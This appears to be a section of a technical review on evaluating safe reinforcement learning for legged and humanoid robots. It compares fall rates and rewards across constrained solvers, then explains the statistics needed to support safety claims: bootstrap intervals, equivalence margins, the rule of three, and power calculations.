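| Fixed penalty, chosen by grid search | 3 in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO, which switches between reward and cost | 0 in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

The fixed penalty, CRPO and ROGER had so few violations that they count as equally safe, so their speeds can be compared directly. ROGER was about twice as fast as the other two. The paper reports a 50% gain, but an increase in speed from 0.3 to 0.6 is a 100% gain. Other methods were less safe even after the search. Two penalties that rise steeply near the limit had estimated violation rates between 16% and 60%, and a Lagrangian method had a rate of 2%.

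The speeds also give two very different estimates of how much the tilt limit slows the robot. With the fixed penalty or CRPO, respecting the limit appears to halve the robot's speed. ROGER kept to the limit with no statistically detectable difference in speed from the unconstrained robot, so the loss on this task is close to zero. The grid-searched penalty was safe, but using its result to estimate the speed lost to safety would give a figure that is far too high.

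In a second experiment, with a simulated one-legged hopper, the two researchers used a weaker penalty baseline, the simulator's default reward weights. ROGER hopped 6.6 metres, 20% farther than the default, with 57% less torque and 59% less tilt. The default weights were never meant to meet ROGER's limits on torque and tilt, so the comparison shows that ROGER improves on a common starting point but doesn't show whether it beats the best fixed penalty.

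### CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in the SafeExplorer experiments

Daneshmand and colleagues gave both constrained solvers an explicit limit of 0.05 falls per episode and checked whether they met it. The cost in the table is the average number of falls per episode in the last 5% of training.

| Robot | Solver | Falls per episode (limit 0.05) | Total falls in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CPO | 0.007 | 17 |
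| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.001 | 9 |
| Ant | CPO | 0.103 | 838 |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.326 | 3,586 |
| Go1 | CPO | 0.956 | 37,364 |
| Go1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.377 | 12,859 |

On HalfCheetah, both solvers easily met the safety constraint. SafeExplorer and CPO had similar numbers of falls, but SafeExplorer earned a reward of 3,855, which is 39% more than CPO's 2,768. The comparison is fair, except that the solvers might have earned more by using their full allowance under the constraint.

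On Ant, CPO fell twice as often as the limit allowed, but SafeExplorer was probably over the limit too. Late in training, SafeExplorer's learner fell 0.12 times per episode with the recovery policy switched off. By then the recovery policy had almost stopped acting, and the return was practically the same with or without it, so the complete system can't have been much safer than the learner alone. CPO and SafeExplorer had nearly the same number of training falls (838 and 866), so they were about equally safe by both measures. Yet CPO earned less than half as much reward. This comparison is stronger evidence for SafeExplorer than its 43-fold reduction in falls against a PPO baseline that never learned the task.

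On the Go1, CPO exceeded its limit by a factor of 19. It fell more than twice as often as plain PPO, which fell 17,458 times, and earned about a tenth of PPO's reward. PPO-Lagrangian had 26% fewer falls than PPO. With its recovery policy off, SafeExplorer's learner fell 0.39 times per episode, about as often as PPO-Lagrangian's. With the recovery policy on, SafeExplorer fell in about 5% of episodes over all of training. The recovery policy therefore accounts for most of the difference in safety between SafeExplorer and PPO-Lagrangian on this robot.

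Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that constrained solvers fail where safety is hard, and they rule out poor tuning as the cause because the same solvers met the same limit on HalfCheetah. However, they ran both solvers with the library's default settings, apart from a few matched to SafeExplorer's, and tuned only the two older recovery methods. Default settings that work on an easy robot like HalfCheetah may be wrong for a more difficult one.

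The limit may also have been out of reach. With 1,000-step episodes, 0.05 falls per episode means one fall in 20,000 steps, and PPO's robot at first fell within 200. A policy that improves from falling at step 100 to falling at step 400 has learned a lot, but it still falls once per episode, 20 times the limit. An unreachable limit would especially hurt CPO, because its practical version ignores the task reward whenever the policy is over the limit and tries only to reduce the cost. The Go1's task reward includes a bonus for staying up and deductions for tilting and sinking, all of which help to teach balance. CPO may have spent most of its training without that help. This hypothesis would explain why it fell more often than PPO, and it also fits CPO's low reward.

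A second test by the same team supports the view that the set-up was at fault. They assigned a cost of 1 to every step outside the safe region, where SafeExplorer's recovery policy would take over, with a limit of 5 such steps per episode. This gives the solver feedback long before a fall. On the Go1, PPO-Lagrangian now earned 4,498, with a cost of 5.1 ± 1.5, slightly over the limit. An untuned solver could evidently learn to walk on this robot while keeping a cost close to its limit.

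However, PPO-Lagrangian did not learn to avoid falls, and it fell at least 10,208 times on the Go1 in this test. On Ant, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both met the new limit but fell at least 11,119 and 8,384 times, respectively. The new cost permits this because Ant's safe region ends at a body height of 0.35 metres, while the failure test counts a fall at 0.30. Dropping those 5 centimetres from rest takes about a tenth of a second, or two control steps, so a robot could collapse in every episode and stay well below a limit of 5.

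The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, with default settings, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian can't hold falls to 0.05 per episode on Ant or the Go1 within 8 to 16 million steps. In the CRAX benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian met its limit on 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but it trained for 500 million steps on each, about 31 times as long as on the Go1. Running the solvers on the Go1 with limits of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and a few different step sizes for λ, would help settle the matter. If the fall rate dropped with the limit down to 0.2 and then stalled, the limit of 0.05 was too strict for this much training. If lowering the limit didn't reduce the fall rate at any step size, the team's conclusion would be much more convincing.

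### How the choice of limit affects the ranking

In the invented sweep, the winner at a limit of 5 falls per 100 episodes differs from the winner at 2, so if a study tests only one limit, the choice of limit may determine the winner.

A uniform cost limit can be much harder to meet on some tasks than on others. Suppose HASARD set a limit of 20 for every task. On level 1 of Detonator's Dilemma, in which the agent shoots explosive barrels, plain PPO has a cost of 14.3 and would pass without any safety training. On level 3 of Volcanic Venture, in which the agent crosses lava, PPO has a cost of 348, so a method would have to cut it by 94%. The first task would reward methods that ignore safety, and the second might make every method look overcautious. Tomilin and colleagues instead chose each task's limit by experiment, aiming for one that was difficult to meet but left some room for error. When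 they trained PPO-Lagrangian on level 1 with tighter and looser limits, tighter limits lowered the reward, in some tasks out of proportion to the change in the limit.

Very strict limits cause a problem for Lagrangian methods, because the weight λ on safety changes by η(J_C − h) after each round of training, where η is the step size, J_C is the average number of falls per episode and h is the limit. With h at 0.05, a robot that falls once in every episode raises λ by 0.95η per round, while a robot that never falls lowers it by only 0.05η. Undoing 100 rounds of constant falling would therefore take 1,900 rounds without a fall. In the meantime λ stays too high, and the robot may do best by barely moving. With h at 0.5, λ would rise and fall at the same rate in these two cases.

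When the limit on falls, h, is zero, the safety weight λ can never decrease, because the number of falls can't be negative. A robot that learns by trial and error will fall early in training, and each fall makes the method permanently more cautious. Once the safety penalty exceeds any reward the robot could earn by moving, the robot can stop learning to walk altogether. A Lagrangian baseline with a limit of zero is therefore likely to perform worse than almost any method that handles safety in another way.

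ROGER's formula is also sensitive to its tilt limit. If the estimated roll and pitch are both 0.1 radians and the limit is 0.2, Δ is 0.25 + 0.25, so speed gets half the weight. If the limit is 0.1, Δ reaches its maximum of 1 and speed gets no weight for the same motion. As the limit approaches zero, even the slightest wobble reduces the weight on speed to zero. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong halved both limits on the hopper, to 0.5 for torque and 5 degrees for tilt. The hopper then spent longer reducing torque and tilt before it began to improve its hopping, although it kept moving forward. A method that starts slowly may look worse only because the experiment ended too soon, so a comparison at a strict limit also depends on the length of training.

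## How many runs and hours a claim about falls needs

Two teams can test the same method on the same robot under the same safety limit and still report very different numbers of falls, because training depends partly on chance. Daneshmand and colleagues trained their port of Recovery RL on HalfCheetah in two separate batches, each with ten seeds and the same settings. One batch averaged 1,298 falls and the other 2,852. SafeExplorer averaged 15.3 falls, so the port had 85 times as many falls in one batch and 186 times as many in the other.

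### How one bad run dominates the average

The batch that averaged 2,852 falls had a standard deviation of 4,883. A fall count can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean is a sign that a few runs had far more falls than the rest. For example, nine runs with about 1,300 falls each and one with about 16,750 would produce these figures.

Fall counts vary this much between runs because each run trains for a fixed number of steps, however often the robot falls. A policy that learns to balance early rarely falls for the rest of its training, while one that fell every 100 steps would fall 80,000 times in 8 million steps. On the Go1, the port's ten runs at one setting had between 523 and 6,916 falls. The worst run accounted for about a third of the falls, and without it the mean would drop from 2,132 to about 1,600.

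Small batches often miss the bad runs, so they tend to make a method look safer and more consistent than it is. If one run in ten goes badly, a batch of three seeds has a 73% chance of including no bad run, and a batch of ten has a 35% chance. When the team halved the radius at which the port's recovery policy takes over on the Go1, three seeds gave 1,335 ± 761 falls and ten seeds gave 1,566 ± 1,033. Both numbers rose, as expected, though a change this small could also be chance.

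The team considers the difference between the port's 1,566 falls and SafeExplorer's 830 ± 216 unresolved, even with ten seeds. If these means and standard deviations are accurate, each method would need roughly 17 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A SafeExplorer run on the Go1 takes about 12 hours on four processor cores, so its seven extra runs would take about three and a half days.

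Counting more falls within each run does not solve the problem. If falls happened independently and at the same constant rate in every run, a count of around 2,852 per run would have a standard deviation of √2,852, or about 53. The actual standard deviation was 91 times as large. Although the batch had 28,520 falls, it provides only ten independent observations of how well the method trains a policy.

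In *ReLoco*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to make a humanoid walk, run and get up after a fall. They tested each version of the policy with 1,250 hard pushes in simulation. The robot got up and resumed its commanded motion in 96.96% ± 0.73 of trials with the full version and 93.36% ± 1.19 with a simplified version. The ± figures measure the variation between five batches of 250 trials. The team trained each version only once, so the result is good evidence that one trained policy is better than the other, but weak evidence that the full method usually trains better policies.

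Daneshmand and colleagues replayed Ant's recovery policy from 16,366 states in a single training run, and it prevented a fall in 91.3% of them. The 95% interval is within half a percentage point of that figure, but they too warn that it applies only to that run.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

The interquartile mean reduces the influence of extreme runs. To calculate it, researchers sort the results, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Suppose ten training runs have these fall counts:

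12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 35, 45, 780

The ordinary mean is 100, although nine of the ten runs had 45 falls or fewer. A quarter of ten is 2.5, which common software rounds down to two, so the interquartile mean is the average of the middle six counts:

(18 + 20 + 22 + 25 + 28 + 35) / 6 = 24.7

A bootstrap interval estimates how much such an average might change if the team repeated the whole experiment. The calculation uses only the existing results:

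1. Draw ten counts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the average of the new set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

One draw might be 12, 18, 18, 22, 25, 25, 35, 45, 780 and 780, which has a mean of 176 and an interquartile mean of 28.3. Over many draws, the interval is roughly 20 to 250 for the mean and roughly 18 to 155 for the interquartile mean. The second interval is still wide because 7% of draws include the bad run three or more times, and discarding the top two counts then leaves at least one 780 in the average. Both intervals are probably too optimistic, since no draw can include a run worse than the worst one observed.

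A laboratory preparing for ten training runs on real robots should plan for about 1,000 falls, not the 247 that the interquartile mean implies. The interquartile mean is useful for comparing how algorithms usually behave, but it discards the worst run, which a robot owner most needs to know about. A good report of training falls gives the mean, the interquartile mean and the number of falls in the worst run.

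### Averaging reductions across robots

A figure that combines results from several robots is hard to interpret for the same reason as the 48.6% figure from 2022, which averaged over several baselines. SafeExplorer had 10% fewer falls than CPO on HalfCheetah (15.3 against 17), 3% more on Ant (866 against 838), and 98% fewer on the Go1 (830 against 37,364). The overall figure can vary widely depending on how these three results are combined.

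| Calculation | Reduction in falls | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three percentage reductions | 35% | 1.5 |
| Take the geometric mean of the three reduction factors | 73% | 3.6 |
| Average the three reduction factors | 94% | 16 |
| Pool all falls and compare the totals | 96% | 22 |
| Average falls per hour across robots, then take the ratio | 97% | 32 |

Pooling gives the most weight to whichever robot falls most. The Go1 had 98% of CPO's falls, so the other two robots barely affect the total. Comparing average falls per hour gives the Go1 even more weight, because it trained for about 44 hours of simulated time and the others for 111. Averaging the percentages gives each robot equal weight, so the near-ties on HalfCheetah and Ant pull the result down to 35%.

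Averaging percentages can also mislead. Suppose a method halves the falls on one robot and doubles them on another. The average of −50% and +100% is a 25% increase in falls, but averaging the reduction factors, 2 and 0.5, gives 1.25, which looks like an improvement. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two factors' product, is 1, or no overall change. It is the best single summary of ratios, but it can't be calculated if a method has no falls on one of the robots. Listing the reduction for each robot avoids the problem, and here it would show that nearly all of SafeExplorer's advantage over CPO comes from the Go1.

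### When two rewards count as equal

Researchers often claim equal reward because a statistical test found no significant difference. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rewards were equal. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a difference. Small or noisy experiments can produce a high p-value even when the true rewards differ, so a high p-value is not evidence that they are equal. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, for example, relied on a p-value of 0.54 to say that ROGER's speed matched the unconstrained robot's.

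To show that two rewards are equivalent, researchers must choose an equivalence margin before seeing the results. This margin is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the rewards, and can claim equivalence at the 5% level only if the whole interval is within the margin.

On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer earned 3,855 ± 958 and PPO earned 3,277 ± 1,088, with ten runs each. The difference is 578 points, and its standard error is

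√(958²/10 + 1,088²/10) ≈ 458.

The difference in reward is not statistically significant (t-test, p ≈ 0.22). Its 90% confidence interval runs from −217 to 1,373 points. If the equivalence margin is 10% of PPO's reward, or 328 points, the upper end is far outside it, so these runs don't establish that the rewards are equivalent.

They do support the weaker claim that SafeExplorer's reward is unlikely to be more than 10% below PPO's, because the lower end of the interval is inside the margin. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. Most claims of "fewer falls at equal reward" need only this, since a higher reward would not count against the safer robot. The claim would fail with a margin of 5%, or 164 points, so researchers should choose the margin in advance.

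Showing that two methods earn equivalent rewards can take many runs when rewards vary this much. If the two methods truly had the same reward, it would take roughly 170 runs of each to have an 80% chance of confirming that their rewards are within 10% of each other. At about three and a half hours per run, the SafeExplorer runs alone would occupy four processor cores for 25 days. On the Go1, a handful of runs would be enough, because SafeExplorer's standard deviation there was only 3% of its reward.

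### What zero falls can show

A test without a fall does not show that the fall rate is zero. Suppose falls happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of no falls in T hours is then e^(−λT). The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

This is the rule of three. It also works for trials, where the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

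| Test without a fall or failure | Exposure | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' efficient gait and catwalk on the A1 | 74 minutes | 2.4 falls per hour |
| Fu and colleagues' humanoid walking and running outdoors | About 10 minutes | 18 falls per hour |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's physical quadruped | Just under 5 hours | 0.6 falls per hour |
| Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' simulated lunar robot | 5,000 episodes | 0.06% of episodes |

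Ten minutes without a fall is therefore compatible with an average of one fall every three or four minutes. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong have much better evidence. They trained a real Unitree B1 from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, and it never fell. The robot dragged a wheeled frame with slack safety ropes, set up so that it would not help the robot balance. Each hour included a three-second pause after each of the 300 episodes and time to turn the robot around, so the upper limit on the fall rate is somewhat higher than 0.6 falls per hour of actual walking.

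The rule of three also applies to training runs. SafeExplorer reached its reward threshold on Ant with all ten seeds. The rule gives an upper limit of 30% for the share of runs that would fail. The exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives 26%, so ten successes out of ten are compatible with one training run in four failing.

These limits assume that falls are independent events, which is often untrue for a robot. Motors get hotter and batteries run down, so a fall may be more likely in the tenth minute of a test than in the first. A fall can also loosen a joint or shift a sensor, making the next fall more likely. Ground conditions also tend to stay the same for a while. If a robot is safe on dry pavement but often falls on wet leaves, an hour on dry pavement provides almost no information about its fall rate in autumn.

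One way to allow for this is to count independent stretches instead of minutes. If conditions stay roughly the same for ten minutes at a time, a 74-minute test covers about seven separate conditions. Seven good results are compatible with up to 35% of conditions being dangerous.

### Hours needed to compare two controllers

Showing that one finished controller falls less often than another takes more data than many hardware experiments collect. Suppose one controller falls twice per hour on average and another falls once, and a team tests each for T hours. If falls occur independently and at random, the square root of each controller's fall count has a standard deviation of about ½, whatever the average count. The difference between the two square roots then has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71.

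With fall rates λ₁ and λ₂, the expected difference between the square roots is (√λ₁ − √λ₂)√T. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if this expected difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Solving for T gives

T = 2.80² / [2(√λ₁ − √λ₂)²] ≈ 3.92 / (√λ₁ − √λ₂)².

For rates of 2 and 1 falls per hour, each controller needs about 23 hours of walking, or 46 hours in total. The team would expect about 46 falls with the first controller and 23 with the second.

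| Falls per hour | Hours per controller |
|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 2.3 |
| 2 against 1 | 23 |
| 2 against 1.5 | 109 |
| 0.2 against 0.1 | 229 |

When comparing fall rates, the number of falls observed matters more than the number of hours tested. Halving the fall rate is easy to detect when robots fall constantly, but takes ten times as long to detect when both robots fall a tenth as often. A smaller improvement also needs far more testing. A drop from 2 falls an hour to 1.5 is half as large as a drop from 2 to 1, but takes almost five times as long to confirm.

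If falls come in clusters, the required time increases in proportion to the variance of the fall count, so a test with twice the expected variance needs 46 hours per controller instead of 23. The formula also applies only to the two trained policies being compared. To show that one training method is safer, a team would need to repeat the test with policies trained from several seeds.

### Small trials on real humanoids

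Hardware tests of humanoids tend to be much shorter. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested FIRM, a controller that softens a humanoid's fall and then gets the robot up again. They compared it with the Unitree G1's own controller and with HoST, another learned controller for standing up. Each controller had ten attempts to get the fallen robot up on each of two surfaces.

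| Surface | FIRM | Manufacturer's controller | HoST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mat | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Plastic sheets over the mat | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten trials are enough to show that FIRM did better than HoST, since a gap of 8 to 0 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. They are far too few to compare FIRM with the manufacturer's controller on the slippery surface. The 95% interval is 44% to 97% for 8 successes in 10 trials, and 35% to 93% for 7. If the true success rates were 80% and 70%, it would take about 290 trials per controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

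Simulation can supply that many trials, but the extra precision helps only if the simulator predicts how the real robot will behave. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests on flat ground, which used hundreds of robots at a time, HoST succeeded 99.4% of the time, but on the real flat mat it succeeded once in ten attempts. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The cause may be the simulator or the way the team transferred HoST to the robot, and more simulated trials would not have revealed either.

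Fu and colleagues tested their controller on the Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid 1.70 metres tall and weighing 64.5 kilograms. As well as testing it outdoors for ten minutes, they kicked the robot and recorded every attempt.

| Robot's activity | Kicks | Stayed up | Fell and recovered | Hardware protection stopped the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 47 | 5 | 34 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
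| Running | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The team reports that the standing robot recovered in all 34 falls after which the controller stayed active. With 34 trials, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%. The eight excluded protective shutdowns matter more, because counting them as failed recoveries would lower the success rate to 34 out of 42, or 81%. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging the learned policy, but an owner would count them because the robot is still on the ground.

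The kicks also can't show whether the robot is steadier walking than standing. It stayed up after 9 of 10 kicks while walking but only 5 of 47 while standing. However, the team did not measure the force of the kicks and may have kicked harder when trying to make the robot fall.

More trials don't correct a fall rate that leaves out failed episodes. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested humanoid controllers on simulated household tasks, usually with 10 or 20 trials per task and one training run per configuration. Its fall rate covers only episodes in which the robot completed the task, so a controller that falls in every failed attempt could have a fall rate of zero.

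### Pushes and graded obstacles

Deliberate pushes make falls frequent enough to compare controllers quickly. If a standard push topples one robot half the time and another a quarter of the time, about 58 pushes per robot would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one push a minute, that takes about an hour per robot, compared with 23 hours to distinguish 2 falls an hour from 1 in ordinary walking.

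The push must have the same force, duration and direction for both robots, and land at the same point in the stride. Fu and colleagues controlled the force in their simulated tests, applying 1,600 to 2,000 newtons to the torso for 0.3 seconds. A push test alone doesn't give a fall rate for ordinary use, which also depends on how often the robot meets a disturbance of that strength.

A test at one strength can also hide differences between controllers, because every robot stays up after a gentle push and falls after a violent one. Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, avoided this by varying the difficulty in small steps. They took their obstacles from laboratory studies of babies learning to walk and rebuilt them in simulation for Cassie, a two-legged robot. The obstacles were slopes of 0 to 90 degrees, drop-offs of up to 1.5 metres, gaps of up to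 1 metre, and bridges 2 centimetres to 1.02 metres wide.

The team divided each range into 101 levels, ran 50 trials at each, for 5,050 trials per obstacle, and plotted the success rate against the difficulty. Fifty trials give only a rough estimate at a single level, within about 14 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. But trials at neighbouring levels add evidence, so the whole curve shows fairly precisely where a controller starts to fail.

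A curve of success rate against difficulty is more informative than one average success rate, because the average depends on how many levels in the test are too hard for any controller. For example, adding near-vertical slopes that no controller can walk down lowers every controller's average, but it doesn't change the slope at which each controller's success rate drops to 50%.

Crowley and colleagues compared controllers trained on different terrain. Those trained on a single obstacle did best on that obstacle, even though they had 20,000 rounds of training and the others had 110,000. On bridges, the controllers with more varied training succeeded less than 78% of the time even at the easiest level. A test on wide, easy paths would not have revealed this weakness.

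Recording movement as well as success helped explain the curves. On slopes, a controller without vision sped up as the slope got steeper, until it failed beyond about 27 degrees. Controllers with vision and varied training began to brake at about 20 degrees and could walk down steeper slopes. At drop-offs, they placed the last step about 8 centimetres from the edge instead of 15, which shortened the step down. Two controllers with the same number of falls could differ in these ways, and the one that adjusts before it reaches the obstacle has more time to avoid a fall.

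Running 5,050 drop-off trials on one physical robot would wear it out. Researchers who study infants have a similar problem, because a baby gets tired or fussy after a few dozen trials. A hardware team could start with a few widely spaced difficulty levels and then run most of its trials near the level where the robot begins to fall, since very easy and very hard levels provide little information.

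Fu, Xu, Crowley and their colleagues each designed their own tests, so their success rates can't be compared. A common test would need to specify the push or obstacle, the floor's friction, the number of trials, and whether a protective shutdown counts as a fall. It would also need to specify how many separately trained policies each team must submit, because otherwise a team could train ten and submit only the best.
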